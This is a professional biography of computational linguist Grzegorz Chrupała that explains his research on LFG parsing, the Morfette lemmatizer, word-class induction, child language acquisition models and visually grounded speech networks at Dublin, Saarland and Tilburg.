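# Grzegorz Chrupała: A Professional Biography

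## Doctoral work in Dublin: learning grammar and word forms from annotated text (to 2008)

Grzegorz Chrupała is a computational linguist at Tilburg University in the Netherlands. The university lists his research focus as computational language learning and its applications in language understanding and text analytics. He took his doctorate at Dublin City University in 2008 and was a postdoctoral researcher at Saarland University in Germany before coming to Tilburg, according to the ScholarLink directory entry *Dr. Grzegorz Chrupala*. His doctoral work dealt with the grammar and word endings of written sentences, while most of his later papers concern neural networks.

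Chrupała's doctoral work used treebanks, which are collections of sentences that people have annotated by hand with their grammatical structure. The sample data for Morfette, the program he developed during the doctorate, includes the Spanish sentence *Gómez sostiene que la propuesta no cambiará*, "Gómez maintains that the proposal will not change". Each word has a lemma, or dictionary form, such as *sostener* for *sostiene* and *cambiar* for *cambiará*. Each word also has a morphological tag, which gives its part of speech and features such as case, number and tense. The tag of *sostiene* is "vmip3s0", which stands for a main verb in the present indicative, third person singular. A treebank adds a tree that groups the words into phrases.

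Lexical Functional Grammar (LFG), the theory the Dublin group worked in, describes a sentence both by its phrases and by relations such as subject and object. An f-structure records these relations. For the example, it would contain the predicate *sostener*, the subject *Gómez*, and a complement that is itself a smaller f-structure, with the predicate *cambiar*, the subject *la propuesta* and a negation. F-structures differ less between languages than phrase trees do, which makes them attractive for machine translation.

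The other tool was the supervised classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to assign one of a fixed set of labels to a new case. From enough tagged sentences it can learn, for instance, that a Spanish word ending in *-ará* is probably a future-tense verb. In much of his doctoral work, Chrupała found ways to turn a piece of grammatical analysis into a choice among labels.

### From English rules to Spanish data

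Hautli, Çetinoğlu and van Genabith (2010) observed in *Closing the Gap Between Stochastic and Rule-based LFG Grammars* that writing a large LFG grammar by hand takes a long time and a good deal of linguistic insight. Josef van Genabith's group in Dublin extracted grammars from treebanks instead. For English, the group trained a statistical parser on the Penn Treebank, ran it on new text, and used an annotation algorithm to work out f-structures from the parser's trees. English word order makes this fairly easy, because a noun phrase to the left of the verb phrase is typically the subject and one to the right of the verb is typically the object. The GramLab project, which Science Foundation Ireland funded through a grant to van Genabith, aimed to do the same for several languages, and Chrupała worked on Spanish.

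The English method had difficulties with Spanish, and *Improving Treebank-Based Automatic LFG Induction for Spanish* (Chrupała and van Genabith, 2006) explains why. Some of these difficulties already had standard solutions. Spanish often omits the subject, and it often doubles an object with a pronoun. In the treebank they used, Cast3LB, 23% of non-pronominal indirect objects were doubled this way. Chrupała and van Genabith handled both phenomena with optional equations, which let a verb or pronoun supply a placeholder only when nothing else in the sentence fills the role. Theorists had no agreed analysis for *la puedo ver* ("I can see her"), where the pronoun attaches to "can" but is the object of "see". For this construction, they chose a conservative treatment, which they called a compromise.

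Word order was the larger problem. About 20% of subjects in Cast3LB came after the verb, and about 11% of direct objects other than pronouns came before it, so position did not reliably indicate function. The treebank labels phrases with their functions, such as SUJ for a subject and CD for a direct object, and the Spanish annotation algorithm had to rely heavily on these labels. In an earlier version of the Spanish system, the parser predicted the labels as part of the category names. This split the noun phrase into many categories, each with fewer training examples.

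Chrupała and van Genabith had the parser produce plain trees, then used a classifier to give each phrase beside a verb a function label or "none". The classifier used the phrase's position relative to the verb, the lemma and part of speech of its main word, whether it was definite, whether it agreed with the verb, whether it referred to a human, and most of the same facts about up to two neighbours on each side. Of the three learning methods they tried, support vector machines, which separate classes by the widest possible margin, did best.

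On trees from the parser, the F-score for function labels (a combined measure of how many labels were right and how many the system found) rose from 59.93 to 66.67. The F-score for the resulting f-structures rose from 72.27 to 75.67, a highly significant difference in a sign test. The second gain is smaller partly because only some phrases carry labels. On the treebank's own hand-made trees the classifier reached 86.87, so parsing errors accounted for much of the remaining error. But even among phrases that the parser had bracketed correctly, the score was only 80.92. The suspected causes were wrongly parsed neighbours and the mismatch between training on perfect trees and working on imperfect ones.

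Chrupała, Stroppa and colleagues (2007), in *Better training for function labeling*, tested the second suspicion on English. They ran the parser over the training part of the Penn Treebank and took their training examples from its flawed output, which resembled the test examples more closely than the hand-made trees did. This closer match, without any new linguistic knowledge, produced a statistically significant improvement and an F-score of 91.47% on the standard test section of *Wall Street Journal* text, the highest reported until then.

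Dublin City University awarded Chrupała the doctorate in November 2008, with van Genabith as supervisor. The hypothesis of his thesis, *Towards a machine-learning architecture for lexical functional grammar parsing* (2008), is that classifiers trained on treebanks can learn morphological features, lemmas and grammatical functions. This would reduce the manual specification in an LFG system and make it more accurate, more robust and less dependent on one language or type of text. Some manual work remained. Function labels still needed a table to convert them into LFG relations, and a linguist still had to work out the treatment of doubled and displaced pronouns.

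### Morfette

In LFG, much of the grammatical information comes from the entries for individual words, so a parser for Spanish needs to know that *pidieron* ("they asked for") is a past-tense plural form of *pedir*. Many systems of the time looked a word up in a dictionary or passed it to a hand-built analyser, then used statistics to choose among the possible analyses. For a word outside the dictionary, most could guess a tag but not a lemma (the word's dictionary form). *Learning morphology with Morfette* (Chrupała, Dinu and van Genabith, 2008), presented in Marrakech that May, described a system that learns to predict both tags and lemmas from annotated text alone.

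Morfette has two classifiers and a search procedure that combines them. Both classifiers are maximum entropy models, also known as logistic regression. Each feature of a word adds weight for or against each label, and the model converts the totals into probabilities. The tagging model uses the word itself, its first one to five letters, its last one to seven letters, and its pattern of capitals, digits and punctuation. It also uses the two preceding words with the tags and lemmas already predicted for them, the next word, and the tags that the next word had in the training data. None of these features is specific to one language.

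Lemmas are harder to predict this way, because a classifier needs a fixed list of labels and nobody can list the lemmas of words not yet seen. Chrupała had found a way round this in *Simple data-driven context-sensitive lemmatization* (2006), where the classifier predicts the change that turns a word into its lemma. The label is a shortest edit script, the shortest sequence of insertions and deletions that converts one string into another. The method reverses both strings before computing the script, so that positions are counted from the end of the word. Inflection in these languages mostly affects the ends of words, so the script then doesn't depend on how long the beginning is.

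| | *pidieron* → *pedir* | *repitieron* → *repetir* |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed strings | noreidip → ridep | noreitiper → riteper |
| Script on reversed strings | delete n at 1, o at 2, e at 4, i at 7; insert e before 8 | delete n at 1, o at 2, e at 4, i at 7; insert e before 8 |
| Script on unreversed strings | delete i at 2; insert e before 3; delete e at 5, o at 7, n at 8 | delete i at 4; insert e before 5; delete e at 7, o at 9, n at 10 |

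The two verbs need different scripts when read forwards, because *repitieron* ("they repeated") has two more letters at the front, but they share one script when reversed. The classifier can therefore apply what it learns from *pidieron* to *repitieron*, even if *repitieron* never occurred in training. To get the lemma, the program applies the edits and reverses the result.

The lemma model uses the word, its beginnings and endings, its spelling pattern and its morphological tag. The tag matters for a form such as *sientes*, which belongs to *sentir* ("feel") if it is indicative and to *sentar* ("seat") if it is subjunctive. Fixing the tag first and the lemma afterwards would make every tagging mistake final, so Morfette searches for a good sequence of tags and lemmas together. It scores a candidate by the formula

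P(m₀…mᵢ, l₀…lᵢ | w₀…wᵢ) = p(lᵢ | cᵢ, mᵢ) · p(mᵢ | cᵢ) · P(m₀…mᵢ₋₁, l₀…lᵢ₋₁ | w₀…wᵢ₋₁)

Here w stands for the words, m for morphological tags, l for lemma classes (the edit scripts), and cᵢ for the context of word i. The score of a sequence up to word i is its score up to the previous word, times the probability of the new tag, times the probability of the new lemma class given that tag.

Trying every combination would take too long, so Morfette uses beam search, which keeps only the best few partial sequences after each word (three in the experiments). Suppose the tagging model gives *sientes* a 0.6 chance of being indicative and 0.4 of being subjunctive, and the lemma model gives *sentir* 0.9 after the indicative tag and *sentar* 0.9 after the subjunctive one. Morfette multiplies the score so far by 0.54 for the first reading and 0.36 for the second. Both can stay in the beam, and later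 words may reverse their ranking, because the models use earlier tags and lemmas as features.

A further rule discards unlikely tags early. It divides a tag's probability by the sum of the probabilities of all tags ranked at or above it, and drops the tag if the ratio is under 0.3. (The inequality in the paper is reversed, which must be a misprint, because it would always drop the most probable tag, whose ratio is 1.) The rule keeps the subjunctive reading at a probability of 0.4 but would drop it at 0.2.

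### Romanian, Spanish and Polish

Chrupała, Dinu and van Genabith chose three languages they knew well enough to examine the errors themselves, and did not tune the features. The test sets held about 13,500 words of Romanian and 10,000 each of Spanish and Polish. They built a baseline from an existing tagger, MBT, and a simple rule for lemmas. If a word had occurred in training with the same tag, they used its most frequent lemma there, and otherwise they left the word unchanged. The table gives joint accuracy, the percentage of words for which both tag and lemma were right, with all available training data.

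| | Training words | Morfette, all words | Baseline, all words | Morfette, unseen words | Baseline, unseen words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romanian | 88,000 | 96.08 | 90.21 | 78.50 | 23.10 |
| Spanish | 168,000 | 95.02 | 90.70 | 71.84 | 31.70 |
| Polish | 219,000 | 84.44 | 73.06 | 63.16 | 10.92 |

The gaps for unseen words are very large partly because the baseline makes no attempt to lemmatize them. In Polish, leaving an unseen word unchanged gives the right lemma about one time in five. The figures for tagging alone give a fairer comparison because MBT had nearly the same features, although its settings were also left untuned. In tagging, Morfette was ahead by a little over two points in Romanian and Spanish and by six and a half in Polish. Chrupała and his co-authors wanted to know how well a general method would do without work on the particular language. They did not compare Morfette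 with the best existing system for each language, and said this was not their aim.

Polish came last despite having the most training data. The weakness was in tagging, which was 84.91% accurate, against 95.55% for lemmas. A Polish word form had on average 2.23 possible tags in the corpus, compared with 1.46 in Spanish and 1.16 in Romanian. Many of these ambiguities arise because different cases of a noun look the same. A masculine noun may have one form for the nominative and the accusative, and a feminine noun one form for the genitive singular and the genitive plural. Chrupała and colleagues found that nearby words often showed whether a noun was singular or plural, though Morfette failed to use them. Case was harder because it often depends on a verb or preposition too far away for the model's features to cover. They doubted that local context would ever be enough. Some of the recorded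 errors came from inconsistent annotation in the Polish corpus, which tags *działanie* ("doing") sometimes as a noun and sometimes as a gerund.

Polish superlatives were a separate difficulty for lemmatization because they add the prefix *naj-* to the comparative. *Wysoki* ("tall") has the comparative *wyższy* and the superlative *najwyższy*. Reversing the words helps with endings but causes a problem here, because the prefix's position then depends on the length of the word. Counted from the end, the prefix occupies positions 8 to 10 in *najstarszy* ("oldest", from *stary*) but 10 to 12 in *najciekawszy* ("most interesting", from *ciekawy*). The scripts therefore differ even though the inflection is the same, and the classifier has to learn a separate label for each word length. Morfette got superlatives right only when they were very frequent.

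### Release and later use

The thesis remedies this with a label that Chrupała called an edit tree. To build one, the program finds the longest stretch of letters that the word and lemma share, keeps it, and applies the same procedure to the letters before and after it. *Najstarszy* and *stary* share *star*, so removing *naj-* becomes an operation at the front of the word, whatever the word's length. The new labels are no better for the two verbs in the earlier example. The longest common stretch is *di* for *pidieron* and *pedir* but *rep* for *repitieron* and *repetir*, so the verbs fall into different classes.

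The public version of the software added edit trees and replaced maximum entropy with a simpler learning algorithm, the averaged perceptron. Chrupała (2010) announced this version from Saarland that January in *Morfette 0.3 released*. It included trained models for Spanish and French.

In his thesis, Chrupała had sought better morphological analysis to improve parsing. Seddah, Chrupała and colleagues (2010) tested whether it did so for French in *Lemmatization and Lexicalized Statistical Parsing of Morphologically Rich Languages*. They trained Morfette on the French Treebank, adding a large lexicon as a source of features, and it got both tag and lemma right for 96.74% of test words. They then replaced each word in the treebank with its lemma and tag, and trained a parser on the result. With hand-checked lemmas and tags, the parser's F-score was 86.83, significantly higher than the 86.13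 for words with hand-checked tags. With Morfette's output, the scores were 85.06 for lemmas with tags and 84.99 for words with tags, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Morfette was accurate, but its mistakes still cancelled most of the parser's potential gain. The paper explained that a wrong lemma or tag creates a combination that was not in the parser's training data. The share of unknown items in the test text rose from 4.89% with plain words to 6.47% with lemmatizing, which should have lowered it. Replacing words with automatically derived clusters of similar words almost eliminated unknown items and gave a score of 85.51. Marie Candito, one of the paper's five authors, had published that method with Benoît Crabbé in 2009.

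Lemmatizers today are commonly Transformer networks pre-trained on large amounts of text, rather than the classifiers Chrupała used, but they still choose an edit script for each word. Toporkov and Agerri (2024), in *Evaluating Shortest Edit Script Methods for Contextual Lemmatization*, trace the technique to the Morfette paper. When they compared three kinds of script on seven languages, a version of Chrupała's came a close second to one that treats capital letters, the beginning of the word and its end separately. The software library spaCy offers a trainable lemmatizer based on edit trees. General-purpose language models can also lemmatize with a handful of examples or none. In *Under-resourced studies of under-resourced languages* (2026), GPT-4o, by then an old model, lemmatized historical Greek with 89% accuracy without any examples and 93% with 500.

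## Postdoctoral research at Saarland University and the move to Tilburg (2008 to 2013)

By November 2008 Chrupała had joined Dietrich Klakow's Spoken Language Systems group at Saarland University. He announced his finished thesis from a Saarland address on 25 November. The week before, the group had taken its question-answering system, Alyssa, to an evaluation in Maryland. Saarland University's *References of Gzegorz Chrupala* [sic] lists him as a co-author of the paper about this work. The German Federal Ministry of Education and Research funded much of his work at Saarland, through the NL-Search project and later EMERGENT.

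In Dublin, Chrupała had trained his programs on treebanks, which are expensive to make and leave out most of a language's words. At Saarland he turned to unannotated text, which costs almost nothing. A program can sort the words in such text into classes according to the contexts they appear in, then pass the classes to a classifier as extra features. The classifier still needs labelled examples, but it can apply what it learns about one word to others in the same class.

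### Names in German text

A named-entity labeller marks the names in a text and classifies them by the kind of thing they refer to. *A Named Entity Labeler for German* (Chrupała and Klakow, 2010) reports that English had several free programs for this, while German had training data but no ready-to-use tool. Chrupała and Klakow built one that distinguishes people, places, organisations and miscellaneous names. Besides the labelled data, it used 32 million words of unlabelled news text and the information boxes of about 218,000 German Wikipedia articles.

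For the news text they used a method that Peter Brown and colleagues had published in 1992. Brown clustering gives each word w exactly one class, π(w), and judges a set of classes by how well they predict the next word:

P(wₖ | wₖ₋₁) = P(wₖ | π(wₖ)) · P(π(wₖ) | π(wₖ₋₁))

The algorithm uses the previous word's class to predict the next word's class, and that class to predict the word. It starts with each word in its own class and repeatedly merges the two classes whose merger worsens these predictions least. One of the resulting German classes contained *Berlin*, *München*, *Köln* and *Hannover*, and another contained surnames such as *Müller* and *Schmidt*. If *Berlin* occurs in the labelled data but *Hannover* doesn't, the labeller can still identify *Hannover* as a place because the two share a class.

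Similar hints came from Wikipedia. For example, an article with a box headed *Staat* ("state") is about a country, so its title is probably a country's name.

The F-score on the test data was 74.69, about seven points higher than without the two extra resources. A Stanford model for German had a reported score of 70.59, but it did not seem to be available. The labeller did much better on people (87.55) than on organisations (64.14). The word classes helped more than the Wikipedia boxes at every amount of training data, and with larger amounts, adding the boxes to the classes did not improve the score. Chrupała and Klakow thought the two sources gave the labeller much the same information. Wikipedia also covered fewer words than the classes did, and most German articles about people had no box.

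Sebastian Padó (2010) addressed the same gap that June with the announcement *Available: German Named Entity Recognition resources*, which offered a free German model for Stanford's software. The model also used classes from unlabelled text (175 million tokens), which raised recall, the share of names found, by up to 10%.

### Word classes with probabilities

In *Efficient induction of probabilistic word classes with LDA* (2011), Chrupała proposed a method that gives each word a probability for every class. Brown clustering puts each word in only one class. *Martin*, for example, can be a first name, a surname or part of a company's name, and Brown clustering can only represent this ambiguity with a special class for words that have the same mixture of uses. It therefore needs a great many classes, and its running time grows with the square of their number.

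Latent Dirichlet Allocation (LDA) was already popular for finding topics in collections of documents. It treats a document as a mixture of topics, and a topic as a set of probabilities for words. Chrupała kept the mathematics and put a word in place of the document, its neighbours in place of the document's contents, and classes in place of topics. The "document" for *Krzysztof* contains *Kieslowski* twice as a right-hand neighbour and *director* twice as a left-hand one, along with eight other entries. The probability of finding neighbour f beside word w is then a sum over the classes k:

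P(f | w) = Σₖ P(k | w) · P(f | k)

The program has to work out both sets of probabilities from the text. It gives every recorded neighbour a provisional class, then goes through them all again and again, 1,000 times in the speed tests, drawing a new class each time. The chance of drawing class k is proportional to

(n(k,w) + α) · (n(k,f) + β) / (n(k) + Vβ)

n(k,w) is the number of w's neighbours currently in class k, n(k,f) is the number of occurrences of neighbour f in class k across all words, and n(k) is the size of the class. V is the number of different neighbours, and the constants α and β give every class a nonzero probability. An occurrence of *Mr.* to the left of *Martin* tends to go to a class that already holds many of *Martin*'s other neighbours and many other occurrences of *Mr.* If half of *Martin*'s neighbours are in a class typical of surnames, *Martin* belongs to that class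 with a probability of about one half.

In the trained model, *Martin* and *Cameron* had similar mixtures of three main classes, which corresponded roughly to surnames, titles with first names, and companies with places. The surname class also included *chief*, for example. The program can also use the probabilities P(f | k) to guess the class of a new word from the words around it, which is not possible with a list of Brown classes.

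Chrupała timed both methods on more than 60 million words of American news. With 50 classes, Brown clustering took 20 minutes and LDA took an hour. With 1,000 classes, Brown clustering took over 110 hours and LDA took four. The longer running time matters because Brown clustering needed 500 or 1,000 classes to recognise names well, while LDA needed 100 or 200.

To test the classes, he added them to existing systems for three tasks. The first was labeling named entities in English with 40 labels, such as *city*, *disease* and *law*. The second was predicting lemmas and morphological tags with Morfette, his program from Dublin. The third was identifying how two nouns in a sentence are related. In "The bowl was full of apples, pears and oranges", for example, the pears are the content and the bowl is the container. The table gives the error rates on the test data as percentages.

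| | No word classes | Brown | LDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named entities, English | 13.42 | 11.82 | 11.70 |
| Tags and lemmas, Spanish | 5.00 | 4.70 | 4.50 |
| Tags and lemmas, French | 7.80 | 7.51 | 7.39 |
| Relations between nouns, English | 26.78 | 25.66 | 22.97 |

LDA did better than Brown every time, but for named entities and French the difference is so small that it could be chance, and the paper reports no significance tests. The main argument for LDA in those two cases is its speed. On relations between nouns the gain was substantial, about as large as the gain from doubling the labelled data. The best system in a 2010 competition on the same data had an error of 17.81% and the runner-up 22.37%, but both relied on parsers and large hand-built databases, and Chrupała's system used neither. The choice of text also mattered. Classes learned from news helped less than he had expected on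 this task, whose sentences come from many kinds of web page, so he learned new ones from the British National Corpus, a more varied collection of 100 million words.

Both methods need all their text at the start. In *Learning from evolving data streams*, Chrupala (2012) studied a task where that is impossible, sending software bug reports to the right team while the vocabulary and labels keep changing. He found that a program that learned from each report as it arrived chose the right part of Google's Chromium browser project 56.7% of the time, compared with 45.4% for a support vector machine retrained at intervals. *Towards Effective Issue Assignment using Online Machine Learning* (2025) still uses this approach.

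### Learning like a child, with Afra Alishahi

Afra Alishahi builds computational models of how people acquire language. She was a postdoctoral fellow in Saarland's department of Computational Linguistics and Phonetics from August 2008 to August 2011, so she and Chrupała were in different groups at the same university. They published their first joint paper in 2009, at a workshop on models of human language acquisition.

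Small children already treat nouns, verbs and determiners differently, and a word's neighbours are a good clue to its category. Most programs that used this clue read a whole corpus and then looked for the best division into classes, but a child's memory is too limited to store years of conversation for later analysis. In *Lexical Category Acquisition as an Incremental Process*, Alishahi and Chrupała therefore investigated whether neighbours are equally informative to an online, or incremental, learner, who must process each word as it comes.

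Their 2009 program compares each new occurrence of a word with the existing classes, using the word and two neighbours on either side. It adds the occurrence to the most similar class if the similarity exceeds a threshold, and otherwise starts a new class. It uses a second threshold to decide whether to merge the enlarged class with another, which lets it repair some early mistakes. The program formed 690 classes from 78,000 words of conversation with a child called Anne.

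The thresholds had to be set by experiment. Chrupała and Alishahi (2010), in *Online Entropy-based Model of Lexical Category Acquisition*, replaced them with a single principle. Good classes should be informative, so that knowing a word's class says a lot about the word and its neighbours, and there should not be too many of them. Entropy, the average uncertainty about a quantity in bits, can express both demands:

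H(X, Y) = H(X | Y) + H(Y)

Y is the class and X is one feature of the occurrence. H(X | Y) is the uncertainty about the feature that remains once the class is known, and it is low when the members of a class are alike. H(Y) is the uncertainty about the class, and it is low when there are few classes or when a few of them contain most of the words. The program's three features are the word, the two words before it and the two words after it. It tries the new occurrence in every existing class and in a new one, adds up H(X, Y) for the three features, and keeps the option with the lowest total. If a new class ties with the best existing one, the program chooses the new class.

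Suppose the program has processed *ball* twice after "want the" and *run* twice after "going to", and has put them in two classes. It then processes *cup* after "want the". For the feature "two words before", joining the *ball* class gives an entropy of 0.97 bits and starting a new class gives 1.52. The other two features give the same entropy either way, because neither *cup* nor the words after it have occurred before. *Cup* therefore joins the *ball* class, which gives the lower entropy. If the words before *cup* had also been new, all the options would have tied and *cup* would have started its own class. The formula implies that, in general, the program starts a new class only when an occurrence shares no feature with any existing class.

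Chrupała and Alishahi trained the program on about 125,000 recorded words that mothers had said to six children between eighteen months and three years old. It formed 944 classes, 442 of which had a single member. One of the large classes contained *going*, *doing*, *coming* and *looking*, but also *back*.

Chrupała and Alishahi tested whether the classes were useful instead of comparing them with parts of speech, the usual test, because, they argued, nobody knows whether children's classes match those of grammarians. In the first task, the program had to predict a missing word from its context. In the second, it had to infer the meaning of an unknown noun or verb from the other words in its class, with the meaning given as a set of features such as "artifact" and "object". In the third, it had to tell a real sentence from a copy with one word moved. All scores run from 0 to 1.

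| | Parts of speech, tagged by hand | Parisien and colleagues' incremental model (2008) | Entropy model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing word | 0.354 | 0.212 | 0.309 |
| Meaning of an unknown word | 0.351 | 0.213 | 0.366 |
| Real or altered sentence | 0.728 | 0.683 | 0.715 |

The entropy model was clearly better than the earlier incremental one, though the earlier model was designed to reorganise its classes over much more data. The results against parts of speech were mixed. The comparison favoured the hand-made tags, which were always correct, whereas the program had to guess the class. When it predicted the missing word from all its classes, weighted by how well they fitted, its score rose to 0.359, slightly above the score for the tags and well above the 0.331 of the best model based on word sequences alone. Parts of speech are probably too broad to indicate meaning, since knowing that a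 word is a noun gives little information about what it refers to. Unlike the 2009 program, this one could not correct an early mistake.

Children learn what words mean while also learning which classes they belong to. *Concurrent Acquisition of Word Meaning and Lexical Categories* (Alishahi and Chrupała, 2012) modelled both kinds of learning together. It extended a model by Alishahi and Afsaneh Fazly that learned meanings by tracking which features of a scene recurred with which words. That model could also use word classes, but people had to supply them. The new version learned the classes with LDA, modified to process each sentence only once, as it arrived.

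When the model hears a word, it decides how strongly to connect it with each feature of the scene, using the formula

a = λ · a(word) + (1 − λ) · a(class), with λ = n / (n + 1)

where n is how often the word has occurred before. For a new word λ is 0, and the model relies entirely on what it knows about the class. After nine occurrences, nine tenths of the weight falls on the word's own history.

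Alishahi and Chrupała built the scenes from dictionary information about the words in each utterance. To imitate the confusion of real life, they mixed in the scene of the next utterance and sometimes left out the meaning of a spoken word. The final score, which measures how high the model ranked the correct features of each word, was 0.626 without classes, 0.659 with LDA classes and 0.672 with parts of speech tagged by hand. The gain from LDA was statistically significant. The difference between LDA classes and hand-tagged parts of speech was not, but with only six sets of data the test could easily have missed a real difference.

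The learning was less simultaneous than the title suggests. For each of the six children, the program first learned classes from speech to the other five, and began learning meanings only when it reached the speech to that child. The result shows that classes learned online help with learning meanings, but not that a learner could start both tasks together with no prior knowledge.

### The move to Tilburg

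Alishahi had by then left Saarland. According to Tilburg University, she became an assistant professor in its Department of Communication and Information Sciences in September 2011. Chrupała still gave a Saarland address in their July 2012 paper. He seems to have been at Tilburg by 2014, when he and three co-authors published a system for texts that mix languages. NLPExplorer's *Grzegorz Chrupala* lists the system as DCU-UVT, which combines the initials of Dublin City University and of Tilburg's Dutch name. Chrupała kept publishing with Klakow's group until 2014.

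Tilburg University's advertisement *Postdoctoral position in multi-task learning for visually-grounded spoken language*, from some years later, describes him as an assistant professor and the leader of the project, which was based in the Department of Cognitive Science and Artificial Intelligence. ScholarLink now lists him as an associate professor.

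## Tilburg, 2013 to 2020: learning speech from images and examining what the networks learned

At Saarland, Alishahi and Chrupała had built the scenes for their word-learning model from dictionary information. At Tilburg they used photographs instead, and replaced word classes with neural networks. A neural network turns its input into a representation, a pattern of internal numbers, and training adjusts the network until these numbers are useful for the task. A Saarland word class could be read as a list of words, but nobody decides what the numbers in a representation stand for, so finding out what a network had learned took new methods. Developing and testing these methods became a large part of Chrupała's work.

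### Deleting words from captions

In 2015 Chrupała, Ákos Kádár and Alishahi introduced Imaginet, which learns from photographs and their written captions. It is a recurrent network, meaning that it reads one word at a time and updates a running representation of the sentence, h:

hₜ = (1 − zₜ) · hₜ₋₁ + zₜ · h̃ₜ

Here h̃ₜ is a candidate state that the network computes from the new word and its previous state, and zₜ, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the candidate used in the new state. When zₜ is 0.2, four fifths of the old value remains, so information from early in a sentence can last to the end.

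Imaginet contains two such networks, or pathways, which share their word vectors. After the last word of a caption, the visual pathway predicts the list of numbers that a separate object-recognition network produces for the photograph. The textual pathway predicts the next word at every point in the caption. Both pathways learn from the same captions, so comparing them shows what difference the task makes.

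To compare them, Kádár, Chrupała and Alishahi (2016), in *Representation of linguistic form and function in recurrent neural networks*, proposed the omission score. They delete one word from a sentence and measure how far the final representation moves:

omission(i, S) = 1 − cosine(h(S), h(S without i))

S is the sentence and i is the position of the deleted word. The cosine is 1 when two representations point in the same direction, so a word scores 0 if deleting it makes no difference.

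One of their examples is the caption "a baby sits on a bed laughing with a laptop computer open". In the visual pathway, *baby* and *bed* scored high, *laptop* scored modestly, and the other words scored very low. When Kádár and his co-authors used the pathway to search for a matching photograph, the full caption returned a photograph of a baby on a bed with a laptop. With *baby* removed, it returned one of a man lying on a bed. The textual pathway's scores were much more even across the sentence.

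The same difference appeared across the captions of 5,000 images. The visual pathway had high scores mostly for nouns, lower scores for adjectives and still lower scores for verbs. The textual pathway was more sensitive than the visual one to determiners, pronouns and prepositions. The low scores for verbs were disappointing because they suggest that predicting a still image is a poor way to learn what verbs mean. Poerner and colleagues later used a different technique, generating the word sequences that most strongly activate each unit, and confirmed that the textual pathway was more sensitive to function words.

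A word's grammatical role also affected its score in the visual pathway, though the overall effect was small. Words such as *dog* and *zebra* scored high as subjects and low as the second part of a conjunction, like *baby* in "a cow and its baby eating grass". In the version of the study in Kádár's thesis, *Learning visually grounded and multilingual representations* (2019), a word's identity explained 49% of the variation in the visual scores, and adding its position and grammatical function raised this to only 52%. For the textual pathway, the figure rose from 36% to 72%, almost entirely because of position. This was to be expected, because the score compares representations at the end of the sentence, and recent words matter most for predicting the next one. Deleting a word can also leave an ungrammatical string unlike anything in the training data, so part of the word's score may reflect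 that oddness.

Kádár defended the thesis at Tilburg on 13 November 2019. Alishahi was the main supervisor and Chrupała the second, and Eric Postma also acted as promotor. In another chapter, written with Desmond Elliott, Kádár trained a system to translate sentences and also to predict an image from each source sentence. Learning to predict images improved the translations, and the system needed no images after training.

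### From phonemes to speech

Imaginet received sentences already divided into words, but children have to find the words themselves because speech has no reliable gaps between them. In *From phonemes to images*, Gelderloos and Chrupała (2016) therefore converted the captions into strings of phonemes, the distinctive sounds of a language, and removed the word boundaries. Their network had three recurrent layers, each passing its output to the next.

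They tested it by having it search 5,000 photographs for the one a caption described. The right photograph was among its top five results 18.0% of the time, compared with 20.5% for a similar network that received whole words and 15.8% for one that added up word vectors and ignored word order. Picking five at random would succeed 0.1% of the time.

Lieke Gelderloos and Chrupała then examined each layer. For one measure, they used a probe, or diagnostic classifier, which is a small model that learns to predict a linguistic property from a network's representations. If it succeeds on new examples, the representations contain information about the property. Their probe predicted whether a phoneme was the last in its word. For the other two measures in the table, they fed pairs of words to the network and measured how similar the representations were. They compared this similarity with people's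 ratings of similarity in meaning and with the number of phonemes that differed.

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in predicting word boundaries | 88% | 86% | 82% |
| Correlation with similarity in meaning | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| Correlation with difference in sound | −0.30 | −0.24 | −0.15 |

Information about sound weakened in the higher layers, while information about meaning grew. For "a metallic bench on a path in the park", the closest sentence in layer 1 was "a man riding a bicycle on a path in a park", which ends almost identically. In layer 3 it was "a stone park bench sitting in an empty green park". The figures for word boundaries are less impressive than they look, because always answering "no boundary" is right 71% of the time, and a classifier that used only single phonemes and neighbouring pairs reached 87%.

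The next network took the sound itself as input. A visually grounded speech model learns from spoken descriptions paired with images or video, without transcripts. *Visually grounded models of spoken language* (2021), a survey, lists the questions such models raise for cognitive science, including whether they develop representations of phonemes and how they divide speech into words. Engineers are more interested in what data the models need, since transcripts are expensive and many languages have few of them.

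Chrupała, Gelderloos and Alishahi (2017), in *Representations of language in a model of visually grounded speech signal*, built a model with two encoders, one for speech and one for images, which place their inputs in the same space. The speech encoder works in four steps:

1. It receives a short list of numbers that describe the sound spectrum, with a new list every 10 milliseconds.
2. A convolutional layer combines neighbouring lists and shortens the sequence.
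3. Four or five recurrent layers process the result in order. They are recurrent highway layers, which can transform their state several times between one moment and the next.
4. An attention layer takes a weighted average over time, with learned weights, and so reduces the whole utterance to one representation, the utterance embedding.

The image encoder is much simpler. It takes the output of an existing object-recognition network and applies a single linear transformation.

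Training brings each utterance closer to its own image than to other images, and each image closer to its own utterance than to other utterances. The quantity to minimise is

Σ₍ᵤ,ᵢ₎ ( Σᵤ′ max[0, α + d(u, i) − d(u′, i)] + Σᵢ′ max[0, α + d(u, i) − d(u, i′)] )

where u and i are a matching utterance and image, u′ and i′ are mismatched ones, d is the cosine distance and α is a margin. Suppose the margin is 0.2 and an utterance lies at a distance of 0.3 from its own image. A wrong image at 0.6 adds nothing to the total, because it is already far enough away. A wrong image at 0.4 adds 0.1, and training pushes it away.

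In the Flickr8K dataset, people had read aloud five captions for each of 8,000 photographs. For the much larger MS COCO dataset, Chrupała and his co-authors generated the speech with Google's text-to-speech system, which gave them one clear voice with no background noise. The table shows how well the models found the right photograph from a caption.

| | Right image in top 10 | Median rank of right image |
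|---|---|---|
| Flickr8K, human speech | 25.3% | 48 |
| Flickr8K, written text | 49.4% | 11 |
| MS COCO, synthetic speech | 44.4% | 13 |
| MS COCO, written text | 56.5% | 8 |

An earlier convolutional model by David Harwath and James Glass had reached 17.9% on the Flickr8K speech. The gap between the speech and text models was much narrower on MS COCO, which Chrupała and colleagues attributed to the amount of data and the simplicity of the synthetic voice. The speech model occasionally did better than the text model. For the misspelled caption "a yellow and white birtd is in flight", the speech model ranked the right photograph first, while the text model, which could not use the unknown word, returned an irrelevant one.

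As in the phoneme network, the lower layers encoded more information about form and the higher layers more about meaning. In the MS COCO model, a probe predicted the length of an utterance best from the second of the five recurrent layers. Another probe identified whether a given word occurred in an utterance with 79% accuracy at the fourth layer, compared with 50% for guessing. Both probes did worse with the final utterance embedding.

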